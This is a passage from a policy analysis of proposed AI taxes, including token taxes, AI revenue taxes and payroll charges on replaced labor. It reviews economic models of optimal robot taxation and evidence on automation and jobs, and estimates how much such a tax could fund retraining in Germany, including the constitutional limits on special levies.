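According to Wossnig, Weinberg chose 10 percent because it is roughly what American employers pay in payroll tax, and he would reserve the money for displaced workers. He has said his own company would be willing to pay.

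Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee introduced the House bill, the most developed of the political proposals, in the summer of 2026. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that its lowest rates would apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less. The tax would fund jobs in fields such as construction, child care and elder care.

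The bill's token tax would matter only when a provider's tokens were worth more than one and a half times its revenue, for example because it gave many of them away. A provider that sold tokens worth $100 million for their full value would owe the larger of $2 million on that value and $3 million on its revenue, so it would pay the revenue tax. The token tax would therefore guard against companies recording too low a price for the AI they sell. The bill also taxes certain transactions between companies in the same group, where artificially low prices are most likely.

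Irwin and colleagues have thought hardest about enforcement. They want the cloud company that runs a model to keep its own record of the tokens, which the tax office can compare with the provider's return. If the numbers can't be verified, the provider would pay on the average number of tokens for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model produced its answers. Irwin and colleagues admit that the first two methods don't work reliably yet, which leaves only these audits for now. With a percentage tax, though, an auditor could mostly rely on invoices. Business customers deduct their AI bills from taxable profit, so their accounts would show whether a provider had reported too little.

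Their design has a bigger problem for anyone who shares Gates's aim. It would tax only final consumption and exempt sales to businesses, which is standard advice for raising money efficiently because taxing what companies use to produce things distorts production. An insurer that replaced its call center with AI would therefore pay nothing, while a student who asked a chatbot for help with an essay would pay the tax.

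Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, proposed the reverse. His campaign told Bloomberg Tax, in *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI*, that his tax would apply to "large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers". His tax fits Gates's aim much better, but it brings back the objection from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, that a token tax makes companies pay simply for using AI.

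### AI on a company's own or foreign computers

Neither a percentage tax on token sales nor an AI revenue tax reaches a company that runs a free model on its own servers, because no one is selling it tokens. A fixed charge per token could reach it in principle, since the software can still count tokens, but the company would have to report its own use. Cuban would exempt free models and AI that people run on their own devices. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and technical monitoring of how companies use them, which is a lot of surveillance to collect a tax.

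Faivre and Cen suggest adding a tax on data centers to cover AI that companies run themselves. They also mention the view that a low tax on bought AI would not lead ordinary companies to develop their own, because that is expensive. But running somebody else's model costs much less than developing one, so the risk that companies avoid the tax is larger than this view suggests, especially among heavy users. A company with a token bill of €1 million would save €100,000 by avoiding a 10 percent tax, which might pay for one engineer to run the servers. A company with a bill of €50 million would save €5 million, enough to hire a department.

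Friedman's remaining objection was that a tax on American providers would in effect subsidize foreign ones. This is a serious problem if the government taxes providers where they run their models. Germany would have little reason to do that, since it imports much of its AI. It could instead tax the tokens that German customers buy, wherever the provider's computers are, as Irwin and colleagues recommend. A large provider with many German customers would find such a tax hard to ignore, though a small one on another continent might never file a return.

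Customers could also buy finished work instead of tokens. A German insurer might pay a firm in India to process its claims, and the firm might do nearly all the work with AI. The invoice would list 40,000 processed claims, not the tokens used. To tax the use of AI, Germany would have to find out how a foreign company had done its work, which even the insurer might not know.

### A payroll charge on replaced labor

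A charge on replaced labor comes closest to what Gates wants, because an employer would pay only when a machine did a person's job. In the simplest version, a company that replaced a clerk would keep paying the clerk's social contributions. These would be based on the clerk's last salary, so nobody would have to measure the "pay" of an AI "worker", which Faivre and Cen consider difficult.

The employer would have to report the replacement. German employers already tell the social insurance system when someone joins or leaves, so the authorities can see that a clerk has left, but not why. She may have retired, the company may have lost a customer, or AI may now do half her work and two colleagues the rest. Irwin and colleagues rate levies based on layoffs from automation as hard to audit.

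Two American bills would collect some of the information. One, which Jacobs co-introduced, would make federal agencies and large companies tell the Department of Labor when they lay people off because of AI. The other, from two Republican and two Democratic senators, would improve the tracking of layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor. Companies might answer honestly if their answers were used only for statistics. But if each layoff they attributed to AI cost them €10,500 a year, many would attribute the layoffs to reorganization instead.

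Even if every company reported honestly, a tax on replaced labor would favor new companies. Suppose an old insurer replaces 300 clerks with AI and pays €10,500 a year for each, or €3.15 million in total. A new insurer that uses the same AI but has never employed a clerk owes nothing, so it can offer cheaper policies and take the old insurer's customers. The clerks still lose their jobs, and the state loses both the charge and their contributions. The old insurer could get the same advantage by setting up a new subsidiary, unless the law treated the whole group as one employer.

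The charge would also need an end date. A company could treat a two-year charge as a one-time cost of automating, but without an end date, an insurer might still be paying in 2050 for a job it had automated long before. A long charge would also make companies more cautious about hiring, since they might owe it for any new job they later automated.

The government could include new companies by comparing each company's staff with an industry norm. If insurers normally employed four people per €1 million of revenue, an insurer with one would pay contributions for the missing three. But a company can also have few employees because it is well run or because it buys services from other companies. As the industry automated, the norm and the charge would both fall unless officials froze the norm at some date and defended it for decades.

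A tax based on Gates's unit of labor would cover the new insurer too, but the labor would again be hard to measure. To convert 40,000 processed claims into hours of clerical work, officials would have to choose between the speed of a clerk in 2020 and that of a clerk who already had good software.

### One clerk and two taxes

Suppose a German employer can't avoid the charge. A clerk earns €50,000 a year, and social contributions of about €10,500 bring the employer's cost to about €60,500. An AI service can do the work equally well for €55,000.

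Without a new tax, the employer saves €5,500 by automating. A 3 percent AI revenue tax raises the price of the service to €56,650 if the provider passes on the full tax, and the employer still automates. A charge equal to the employer's contributions raises the cost of automating to €65,500, so the employer keeps the clerk. The table repeats the calculation for a service that costs €15,000.

| | AI service at €55,000 | AI service at €15,000 |
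|---|---|---|
| Cost of the clerk | €60,500 | €60,500 |
| AI service without a new tax | €55,000 | €15,000 |
| AI service with a 3% revenue tax | €56,650 | €15,450 |
| AI service with a €10,500 charge | €65,500 | €25,500 |
| Employer's choice with the revenue tax | AI | AI |
| Employer's choice with the charge | Clerk | AI |

In the first case, the tax system causes the replacement. Before contributions, the clerk is €5,000 cheaper than the AI, and the employer prefers the AI only because it has to pay contributions on top of her salary. The charge removes this advantage. It would change the decision for any AI service that cost between €50,000 and €60,500. The revenue tax would change it only if the AI already cost almost as much as the clerk, between about €58,700 and €60,500.

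The difference comes mostly from the rates. Weinberg's 10 percent tax, if the provider passed it on in full, would raise the price of the €55,000 service to €60,500 and leave the employer with no financial reason to prefer the service or the clerk. At 20 percent, a revenue tax would protect the clerk about as well as the charge does in this case, but it would also raise the price of AI for employers who weren't replacing anyone. A slower write-off wouldn't affect the decision, because the employer is buying a service.

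At €15,000 the AI is so cheap that the employer automates under either tax, saving €45,050 with the revenue tax and €35,000 with the charge. The revenue tax brings in €450 a year and the charge €10,500. To keep the clerk in her job, the government would need a revenue tax of more than 300 percent or a charge of more than €45,500, which is nearly her whole salary.

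## What such taxes would do to automation and jobs

When a tax leads an employer to keep a clerk, society gives up the savings from the AI that would have replaced her. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what she would have done next and who would have received the savings. Most economists who have modeled the question favor a small tax on labor-replacing machines for a few decades, or no tax at all. This gives some support to Gates's proposal but little to Wildberger's, since a tax on AI revenue applies both to AI that replaces people and to AI that helps them. Factory employment has sometimes risen after governments made machines cheaper, which counts against Gates's proposal too.

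### Why the usual advice is not to tax machines

In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government should tax what people earn and what they buy as consumers, but not what companies use to produce other goods and services. Economists call this the production efficiency theorem. Under it, steel, trucks, robots and an insurer's AI service would be exempt.

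Suppose a factory can weld a part by robot for €90 or by hand for €95. A 10 percent tax raises the cost of the robot to €99, so the factory welds by hand, and the country spends €95 of resources on a job it could have done for €90. The state collects no tax, because the factory never uses the robot. Without the tax, the country would save €5, and the state could give some of it to the welder by adjusting other taxes.

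To compensate the welder without waste, the state must be able to tax each kind of labor at its own rate, so that a welder can pay less than an engineer with the same income. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) explain in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* that the state needs enough separate taxes to affect every relative price in the economy. The theorem also assumes competitive markets, with no untaxed monopoly profits and no harm that buyers and sellers ignore.

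Real tax systems don't meet the first condition, because they mostly tax people by income, not occupation. But a robot tax can help low earners only if robots also change what one kind of worker earns compared with another. If one engineer could always do the work of two welders, engineers would earn twice as much as welders however many robots there were, and a robot tax would only waste resources.

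### Narrowing the wage gap

In the model that Rebelo and colleagues use, robots replace workers in routine jobs and make everyone else more productive, so each new robot widens the wage gap between the two groups. The government wants to give routine workers more money, but it can observe only incomes, so redistribution gives better-paid people a reason to work less.

Suppose a routine worker earns €20 an hour and makes €800 in a 40-hour week, while an engineer earns €40 an hour. If the state is very generous to people who make €800 a week, the engineer may decide to work 20 hours and take the benefits too. Suppose a robot tax then raises the routine wage to €21 and lowers the engineer's to €39. The engineer would have to work about 21.5 hours to match the routine worker's €840. Working less has become slightly less attractive to the engineer, so the state can afford to be slightly more generous.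 The best tax balances this benefit against the resources factories waste by welding by hand.

The 2020 revision of the paper puts the best robot tax at about 5 percent in the first decade and zero after three decades. People in the model choose an occupation before they start work and can't change it later. Helping today's routine workers therefore doesn't affect anyone's choice of career, but helping future ones would encourage young people to train for jobs that robots are about to take. For this reason, the tax in the model ends when the current generation retires. By then, however, a new government will have routine workers who can't change occupation, and so a reason to extend the tax. If young people expect the extension, they have less reason to avoid routine jobs.

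Rebelo and colleagues also disagree with Gates's argument about lost income tax. In their model, automation increases output and total tax revenue, so the state has no lost revenue to replace. This is less reassuring for Germany, which can't count on taxing income earned at American AI companies.

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, rely on the same effect on wages but avoid assumptions about how robots and workers divide up tasks. They only need to know how much robots change wages at different points of the income distribution. At each point, they multiply four numbers:

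Marginal income tax rate × labor earnings per dollar spent on robots × labor supply factor × effect of robots on the wage gap

The best robot tax is roughly the average of the results across all workers. American data from 1990 to 2007 imply that 10 percent more robots widened the wage gap between neighboring tenths of the wage distribution by about 0.05 percent on average. But American workers earned $245 for every dollar companies spent on robots, so even a tiny effect on wages is large compared with the cost of the robots. The resulting tax is 4.28 percent.

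The labor supply factor measures how strongly people's working hours respond to pay. In the baseline calculation, people who get a raise work more. If the extra income also made them want enough free time to keep their hours unchanged, the factor would rise from a third to a half and the best tax would rise to 6.42 percent.

These figures come from a manuscript. The published version recommends a tax of between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value, according to *Should we tax robots?*, an article by MIT's news office (Dizikes, 2022). Werning said that people who want a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". Costinot and Werning also show that the best tax may fall as robots spread, even while inequality grows, because each additional robot then changes wages less.

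*Optimal Taxation of Robots* (Thuemmel, 2018) extends the two-group model to include manual workers whose jobs are hard to automate, such as cleaners. They tend to earn less than routine workers, who are in the middle of the wage distribution. A robot tax raises routine workers' pay, which narrows the gap between them and higher earners but widens the gap between them and manual workers, so the best policy could in principle be a robot subsidy. For the United States, Thuemmel still found that a small tax was best. The best tax was about half as large when the model let people change occupations, because some non-routine workers moved into routine jobs and undid part of the wage increase.

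In the published version, Thuemmel (2023) found that it was best to subsidize robots while they were expensive and to tax them only once they became cheaper. Most of the benefit came from improving the income tax, and taxing robots differently from other equipment added almost nothing. Economists who agree on the mechanism disagree about whether the tax should rise or fall as robots get cheaper, which makes it hard to write a schedule of rates into law.

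### Giving displaced workers time

In the models discussed so far, some efficiency is given up for the sake of equality. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that slower automation can be efficient even if the government doesn't care about equality. Displaced workers need time to find a new occupation, may go through unemployment or retraining, and lose some of the value of their skills. Meanwhile, they can't borrow enough against their future earnings.

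A company deciding whether to automate now or in three years compares the profits using the interest rate. At 5 percent, it values €100 today as much as €105 next year. A clerk who has lost her job and used up her savings may prefer €100 today to €150 next year. Delaying automation would preserve her income in the years when she needs it most, but the company has no reason to consider that.

Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to American data, including wages in different occupations since 1980. Under the best tax in the model, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway. Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent more consumption. Other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations 0.08 percent, since they get the benefits of automation later.

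This is probably the best academic support for Gates's remark in 2017 that it was worth slowing automation "somewhat" while governments worked out how to help people. But Beraja and Zorzi calculate that about $20,000 in wage supplements for the average displaced worker would help that person as much as the tax does. The total cost would be orders of magnitude larger than the budget for Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American program for workers who lose their jobs to imports. If a state paid displaced workers enough, and early enough, that they didn't need to borrow, this reason for slowing automation would disappear. This also gives some support to Wildberger's approach of paying for the transition, though retraining without an income to live on wouldn't solve the problem.

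| Model | Reason for the tax | Best rate | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues, 2020 revision | Robots widen the wage gap, and current workers can't change occupation | 5.1%, 2.2% and 0.6% in the decades from 2018, 2028 and 2038 | Zero |
| Costinot and Werning, 2022 manuscript | Robots widen the wage gap | 4.28% | May fall as robots spread |
| Thuemmel, 2018 version | Robots widen the gap between routine workers and the top | 1.8%, or 0.86% if people can change occupation | Close to zero as robots get cheap |
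| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers move slowly and can't borrow enough | About 5%, rising to 7% over a decade | About zero by year 25 |

The gains are small as well. In Thuemmel's 2018 version, a robot tax is worth $21.14 per person a year if people can't change occupations and $9.22 if they can. Beraja and Zorzi find a larger overall gain of 0.20 percent of consumption, or $100 a year for someone who spends $50,000. The estimates are also less independent than they appear in the table, because Thuemmel takes the effect of robots on wages from the same American study as Costinot and Werning.

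Nakatani and Miyamoto, in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, conclude that the best robot tax is zero. But they compare economies that have already adjusted to automation, so their result has little bearing on the decades of adjustment, when Beraja and Zorzi find the tax useful.

Another argument for a corrective tax, which Faivre and Cen attribute to Falk and Tsoukalas, is that workers who lose their jobs to AI buy less from other companies. The company that dismisses them ignores those lost sales, so companies together automate too much. The effect is probably strongest when layoffs come quickly and the savings go to people who spend little of them. If the savings lower prices, customers have more money left for other things, and much of the lost demand returns.

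### From robots to AI

These findings don't necessarily apply to AI. Costinot and Werning use data on industrial robots, as does Thuemmel (2018). Rebelo and colleagues define robots more broadly, as anything that replaces routine workers and makes non-routine workers more productive. A chatbot that answers standard customer questions fits that definition, but AI that replaces a well-paid programmer doesn't. Taxing that kind of AI would protect the programmer's salary and might make software more expensive for people who earn less.

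*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) starts from the fact that earlier automation widened the gap between routine and non-routine workers, which is the usual reason for a robot tax. AI seems to narrow that gap, so the reason is missing at first. In the paper's analysis, taxing AI becomes optimal when workers in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones, which could happen soon. Wildberger's plan to retrain people for the skilled trades or care assumes much the same switch, so high demand for that retraining among office workers would suggest that it is time for an AI tax.

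In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) look further ahead and mostly agree with Diamond and Mirrlees. In their first stage, AI takes over much of human work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. They recommend that governments rely on consumption taxes at this stage. These can include taxes on tokens and robot services if they apply only to final consumers, but a tax on robots or computing power would discourage useful investment. Korinek and Lockwood would mainly tax AI systems' capital directly only in a second stage, when AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. In their simplest model, the best rate for this tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent a year.

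They allow one exception that is relevant to Gates's robot tax. A tax on labor-replacing technology can lead developers to work on tools that make workers more productive instead. This can be worthwhile when redistributing income is costly, an argument they take from Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. But steering technology this way no longer works once human labor has lost most of its value. A robot tax would therefore be most useful early in the transition, when many jobs can still be protected but it is hardest to prove that they need protection.

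### What happened to jobs when machines spread

A cheaper machine can reduce or increase employment. Suppose a plant with 100 workers buys a machine that replaces five of them. If the plant sells no more than before, it employs 95. If its lower costs let it sell 10 percent more, it needs nine or ten more workers and employs 104 or 105. We can't determine which effect is larger from a model that assumes machines mainly replace people.

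In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021) studied tax breaks that made equipment cheaper for American manufacturers. They used confidential census data on individual plants and a difference-in-differences design to compare changes at plants that benefited more with changes at plants that benefited less. Plants that benefited more invested more and employed more people, but neither wages nor productivity grew as a result. Demand increased most for production workers, who work directly with the machines.

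This counts against Gates's complaint that write-offs push companies toward replacing people, because in these plants the additional sales had a larger effect on jobs. If the effect also works in reverse, ending the write-offs would reduce factory employment. However, the plants that gained may have taken customers from others, so total manufacturing employment may have risen by less. The tax breaks also covered equipment of all kinds, most of which wasn't designed to replace workers, so the result may not hold for automation equipment.

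Studies of robots alone are more worrying. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American regions whose industries adopted robots at different rates between 1990 and 2007. As Dizikes reports, one more robot per 1,000 workers reduced wages by about 0.4 percent and the share of people with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points, and each additional robot in manufacturing replaced about 3.3 workers.

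The results were different in Germany, which had far more robots per worker. Wolfgang Dauth and three co-authors followed German workers and regions from 1994 to 2014 in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021). Regions with more robots lost manufacturing jobs but gained as many in services. Workers already in the factories were, if anything, more likely to stay with their employer, often in a new role. Young people were hurt most, because companies created fewer factory jobs for them to enter.

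The early evidence on AI shows a similar pattern for the young. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI tends to automate work, with no similar decline where it mostly assists people. But the effect of AI is hard to separate from other influences on the hiring of young programmers in those years, such as higher interest rates.

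Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found much smaller effects in Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than about 2 percent. Both results can be true, because an average over all workers can hide a fall in entry-level hiring. Both studies cover AI that was much less capable than today's, so the Danish result shouldn't reassure anyone about the next few years.

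### A small price rise on all AI

A 3 percent AI revenue tax would raise the price of AI by up to 3 percent. That is within the range of optimal robot tax rates in the models, but those taxes apply to machines that replace workers. The revenue tax would also apply to AI that helps workers, such as software that writes up a nurse's notes.

Suppose customers use 1 percent less AI for each 1 percent increase in its price, and a third of AI use replaces workers. A 3 percent price increase would then reduce total use by 3 percent. If every kind of use fell equally, only a third of the reduction would protect jobs, and the rest would come from AI that helps workers or does things nobody did before.

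In practice the split would probably be worse. An employer who saves €45,000 a year by replacing a clerk won't change his mind over another €450, but a small company that is unsure whether an AI assistant is worth the subscription might. The tax would therefore mostly discourage uses with small benefits, which rarely include replacing a whole salary. Where replacement does save little, the tax would prevent a little of the "so-so automation" that worries Acemoglu and his co-authors, but it would also prevent useful assistance.

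Falling prices would soon cancel even this effect. If the price of AI with a given ability halves every year, a 3 percent tax postpones the day it becomes cheaper than a worker by about 16 days. A 7 percent tax, the peak rate in Beraja and Zorzi's model, would postpone it by about five weeks. For robots that get 5 percent cheaper each year, the same 7 percent tax would postpone that day by a year and four months. This difference is perhaps the biggest reason not to apply rates from the robot models to AI.

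Wildberger's plan to let growth come before the tax would matter more for robots than for AI. If companies expect a robot tax in three years, they have a reason to buy robots now, so announcing the tax would speed up automation. They can't stockpile AI tokens, although they could sign long contracts before the tax begins. A delayed AI revenue tax would do little to change hiring in the meantime, which suits Wildberger's aim as a minister of getting companies to adopt AI.

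### A charge on replacement

A charge on replaced labor would not apply to the nurse's software. It would also be far higher than the taxes in the models. Contributions of €10,500 equal 19 percent of the price of a €55,000 AI service and 70 percent of the price of a €15,000 one. The wage-gap models can't justify such rates. The better argument for the charge is still that it removes the advantage that social contributions give machines over workers.

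To charge only for harmful replacement, the state would need to know whether AI took over the job, whether the worker will struggle to find another, and when the charge has served its purpose. The models largely assume that this problem doesn't exist. Rebelo and colleagues, for example, let the government observe every robot purchase, which is reasonable for welding arms but not for an AI service that many employees share. Irwin and colleagues call such levies hard to audit, but they are referring only to the difficulty of knowing whether AI took over the job.

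The German and American evidence points to another gap in a charge triggered by dismissals. If companies automate mainly by hiring fewer young people, the charge never applies. An insurer could stop taking on trainees, let its older clerks retire and, ten years later, have the same number of employees as if it had dismissed people, without paying anything. The charge would protect people who already have jobs, who did comparatively well in both countries, but it would also make companies more cautious about hiring, which would mostly hurt young people.

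Taxing companies against a staffing norm for their industry would cover jobs they never filled, but officials would have to decide how many trainees an insurer, for example, should have. A subsidy for hiring young people might be easier, because the state can see when someone starts a first job and wouldn't have to find out why others weren't hired.

### If only one country acts

The models by Rebelo and colleagues and by Beraja and Zorzi describe a single economy with no competitors abroad. For Germany, the effect on jobs would depend on whether the work can move. A hospital in Leipzig must treat its patients there, so a charge on replacing its staff could delay automation. But a German car parts maker competes with factories in the Czech Republic. If the tax stops it from automating and its rivals automate anyway, it may lose orders and lay off the workers the tax was supposed to protect.

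A low tax on industrial robots probably wouldn't drive many companies away. American workers earned $245 for every dollar companies spent on robots, so a 5 percent robot tax would have cost employers only about 0.02 percent of workers' earnings. The burden would be much heavier in the car industry, which uses many robots. It is also somewhat reassuring that average employment didn't clearly change after South Korea cut its tax credit without other countries doing the same. But that cut was small, and a charge of €10,500 for each clerk would give companies a much stronger reason to leave.

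A German insurer could avoid the tax by moving its claims department to a subsidiary in Vienna and automating it there. Germany would lose the jobs and collect nothing from the tax. A country can sometimes prevent this by taxing imports from places without the tax, but EU members can't put tariffs on one another's goods or services. Even at the EU's outer border, officials would have to find out how much AI went into each product.

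An AI revenue tax is easier for one country to impose than a robot tax, because it depends on where the customer is. German companies that compete abroad would still pay up to 3 percent more for AI than their rivals. If AI makes up 2 percent of a company's costs, the tax would add at most 0.06 percent to them, which is unlikely to decide where the company builds its next factory.

A tax in Germany alone would also be less likely to steer technology away from replacing workers. Developers might build different tools if the whole EU or the United States taxed those that replace workers, but few would redesign a product just for Germany. German companies would continue to get better and cheaper AI from abroad, designed for countries without such a tax.

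## How much money an AI tax could raise for retraining

A 3 percent tax on the AI software that customers in Germany buy would raise about €480 million in 2026. The Federal Employment Agency already spends more than eight times as much on training. So the tax could pay for only a small part of the change Wildberger describes, and the state would find it hard to reserve even that money for retraining.

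### How much AI revenue there is in Germany

The best current figures come from the digital industry association Bitkom, which uses data from the market research firm IDC. Bitkom's *28,7 Milliarden Euro für KI* (2026) puts the German AI market at €28.7 billion in 2026, 48 percent more than in 2025. *KI-Boom in Deutschland* (Hesse, 2026) breaks this down into €16.0 billion for software, €6.8 billion for services and €5.8 billion for hardware.

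Software is the closest match to what an AI revenue tax would cover. A tax on AI services might also cover the consultants who install the software, but hardware is a poor fit because a company that buys a server hasn't bought any AI. Bitkom also gives a figure of €11.5 billion for generative AI, which produces text, images or code and seems to be what most people now mean by AI. That figure is 40 percent of the whole market, so it probably includes some hardware and consulting.

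The narrowest figure is €3.1 billion for "AI platforms", in Bitkom's *Halbjahres-Konjunktur in der Digitalbranche 2026* (2026), and Bitkom warns that it covers only part of the AI business. *Der Deutschland Case* (2026), from the internet industry association eco, gives the widest figure: more than €120 billion of revenue in Germany from product innovations supported by AI. That presumably includes the full price of a machine tool with some AI inside.

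The table applies the British, French and Austrian digital services tax rates to each figure. Wildberger has proposed none of these rates.

| What the tax covers | Revenue in 2026 | 2% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI platforms | €3.1 billion | €62 million | €93 million | €155 million |
| Generative AI | €11.5 billion | €230 million | €345 million | €575 million |
| AI software | €16.0 billion | €320 million | €480 million | €800 million |
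| AI software and services | €22.8 billion | €456 million | €684 million | €1.14 billion |
| Whole AI market, with hardware | €28.7 billion | €574 million | €861 million | €1.44 billion |
| All products supported by AI (eco's figure, year not specified) | €120 billion | €2.4 billion | €3.6 billion | €6 billion |

The choice of tax base affects how much money the tax raises much more than the rate does. Raising the rate from 2 to 5 percent multiplies the money by two and a half, while widening the base from AI platforms to everything supported by AI multiplies it by almost forty. Wildberger's phrase, revenue "with this technology", could mean either base. On the widest reading, a 3 percent tax would raise nearly as much as the agency's whole training budget, but it would fall on much of German industry.

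Actual receipts would be lower than the figures in the table because the reconstructed tax exempts smaller companies and the first €25 million of each large company's German AI revenue. If 20 companies paid the tax at 3 percent, the €25 million allowance would reduce receipts by €15 million. The exemption for smaller companies could reduce them by far more, depending on how much AI software comes from small firms, which the market figures don't show.

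The state would also lose some profit tax. Suppose AI companies passed the full €480 million on to German business customers. Those customers would deduct the higher bills from their taxable profit, and at a profit tax rate of about 30 percent they would pay €144 million less tax. The state as a whole would gain €336 million.

However, the AI market is growing quickly. It is forecast to reach €40.3 billion in 2027, when a 3 percent tax on software revenue would raise about €670 million if software keeps its share of the market. Extending this trend much further is risky, because part of the recent growth probably comes from counting more products as AI. Bitkom's *Deutscher KI-Markt wächst um ein Drittel* (2023) expected a market of €6.3 billion in 2023 and 30 percent growth the year after, which makes about €8.2 billion in 2024. To reach Hesse's figure of €19.4 billion for 2025, the market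 would have had to grow by 137 percent in a single year.

Longer-term forecasts are even less useful. A summary by Hightech Agenda Deutschland, the federal government's technology program, cites estimates ranging from €53 billion by 2032 to €440 billion in 2034. The larger number is potential value added, including productivity gains across the economy, so most of it would not be revenue for AI companies.

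### What the money would buy

The Federal Employment Agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit) plans to spend €4.2 billion on training support in 2027, almost €0.2 billion more than it expects to spend this year, according to its *BA-Haushalt 2027* (2026). An extra €480 million would increase that budget by 11 percent. That is a worthwhile sum, but the agency recently managed a larger increase without an AI tax. Its *BA budget for 2026* set aside €0.69 billion more than the year before, partly because the agency took over training costs from the job centers, which look after people on basic income support.

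The federal government funds job centers separately. It planned to give them €4.7 billion in 2026 to help people into work, up from €4.1 billion in 2025, according to EFAS's *Eingliederungsleistungen im Bundeshaushalt 2025 und 2026* (2025). This budget covers more than training, so adding it to the agency's €4.2 billion would overstate what Germany spends on courses.

The number of people the tax could retrain depends mostly on whether it also has to cover their living costs during the course. German retraining usually leads to a full vocational qualification. An electrician's apprenticeship takes three and a half years, but retraining as an electrician normally takes 28 months. Course fees vary, but at a reasonable assumption of €900 a month, they come to about €25,000 per person.

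The trainee also needs an income during the course. A single clerk with no children who earned €50,000 would get unemployment benefit of about €1,650 a month. The agency would also pay around €1,300 a month into her health, care and pension insurance. Over 28 months, these payments come to more than three times the course fees. The total cost, including fees, is about €109,000.

This table shows how many people could start a course each year if the tax applied to the €16 billion of AI software. The costs per person are assumptions, not official averages.

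| Tax rate | Money per year | People, if the tax pays only course fees | People, if it also pays living costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | €320 million | 12,700 | 2,900 |
| 3% | €480 million | 19,000 | 4,400 |
| 5% | €800 million | 31,700 | 7,300 |

The first column overestimates how many people could be retrained. The second somewhat underestimates it, because many displaced clerks would draw unemployment benefit for several months anyway. Still, no plausible mix of the two would pay to retrain hundreds of thousands of people. For comparison, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Förderung beruflicher Weiterbildung* (2026) counts about 81,000 people on basic income support who started publicly funded training in 2025. Many of them presumably took shorter courses.

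Training as a nurse takes three years, even for people who are retraining, and the trainee has an employment contract. Hospitals, care homes, the states and the long-term care insurance pay into funds that cover her pay and much of the cost of her school, so the agency's bill is much smaller. But a trainee nurse starts on roughly €1,500 a month before deductions, little more than a third of what the clerk earned. For someone with a mortgage, that may rule out the course unless the government tops up her income. Revenue from an AI tax might do more good here if it supported trainees' incomes than if it paid course fees.

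A finance minister would also be tempted to spend the tax revenue on the agency's other bills instead of retraining. The agency budgeted €25.66 billion for unemployment benefit in 2026 but will spend about €30.8 billion. The overrun is more than ten times the €480 million that a 3 percent tax on AI software would raise. The agency expects a deficit of €8.2 billion in 2027, and its debt to the federal government could reach €18.7 billion by the end of that year.

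### Why the state can't simply reserve the money

The money from an AI tax would go into the general budget. Even if parliament wrote a purpose into the tax law, a later parliament could remove it just as easily. Governments more often make a political promise about how they will use the money than write it into law. In 1999, Gerhard Schröder's government raised energy taxes and promised to use the money to hold down pension contributions. The revenue went into the federal budget, and the government then paid a larger subsidy to the pension insurance. It could fund retraining the same way, through a larger federal grant to the employment agency.

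A promise to spend AI tax revenue on retraining doesn't guarantee any extra training. If the government adds €480 million from an AI tax and cuts €480 million of ordinary training money, it has kept its promise, but no additional people get training. *Weniger Geld für berufliche Bildung geplant* (2026), from the metalworkers' union IG Metall, describes cuts to vocational education already planned in the draft federal budget for 2027. They are mostly small, such as about €3 million less for career guidance, but they reduce training funding, which a retraining program is meant to increase.

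A special levy with its own fund would offer more protection, but the Federal Constitutional Court allows such levies only as rare exceptions. They take money from one group outside the ordinary tax system and are partly exempt from parliament's control over the budget. The leading case on such levies is about training.

In 1976, West Germany had too few apprenticeships, and parliament passed a law that let the government charge employers a levy of up to 0.25 percent of their payroll, with the first 400,000 marks exempt. The money would help employers who offered additional training places. The government couldn't collect the levy if the supply of places exceeded demand by 12.5 percent or more. The constitutional court struck the law down in December 1980 because the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, hadn't consented to it. But the court accepted the levy itself as a special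 levy, and its reasons became the test for later special levies.

A platform levy would have to meet the same conditions: a distinct group of payers, a particular responsibility on their part and, normally, a benefit to the group. The payers must already have something in common besides being named in the law, and must be more closely connected to the levy's purpose than other taxpayers are. If the levy is permanent, parliament has to check from time to time whether it is still justified.

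Employers met the court's test. German companies provide the practical half of an apprenticeship, so the court considered them responsible for offering enough places. They also benefit as a group from having skilled workers to hire, even though some train nobody. In 2003 the court used similar reasoning to accept levies on care homes and care services that spread the cost of training geriatric nurses.

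A levy on AI companies would be hard to justify at each step. A chatbot developer, a maker of translation software and SAP sell very different things, and their common feature is the technology the levy would define. A court might accept them as a group if the law covered only providers of general-purpose models. Responsibility is harder to show, because the employer decides to dismiss the clerks. A developer could fairly argue that it is no more responsible for training nurses than spreadsheet makers were for retraining bookkeepers.

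The state might reply that developers advertise their products as a way to save on staff. A company that sells labor savings can hardly deny a connection to job losses, but that connection doesn't show that AI companies would benefit from the fund. A fund that taught office workers to use AI would have a better chance in court, because the companies paying into it would gain more capable customers, but Wildberger's examples were the skilled trades and care.

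A 1994 ruling suggests the court would be strict. West German electricity customers had paid a surcharge, the *Kohlepfennig*, to support domestic coal mining. The court struck it down because everyone uses electricity and a secure supply is in the interest of the whole public. A labor market that can cope with AI is also in everyone's interest, which is normally a reason to pay for it out of taxes.

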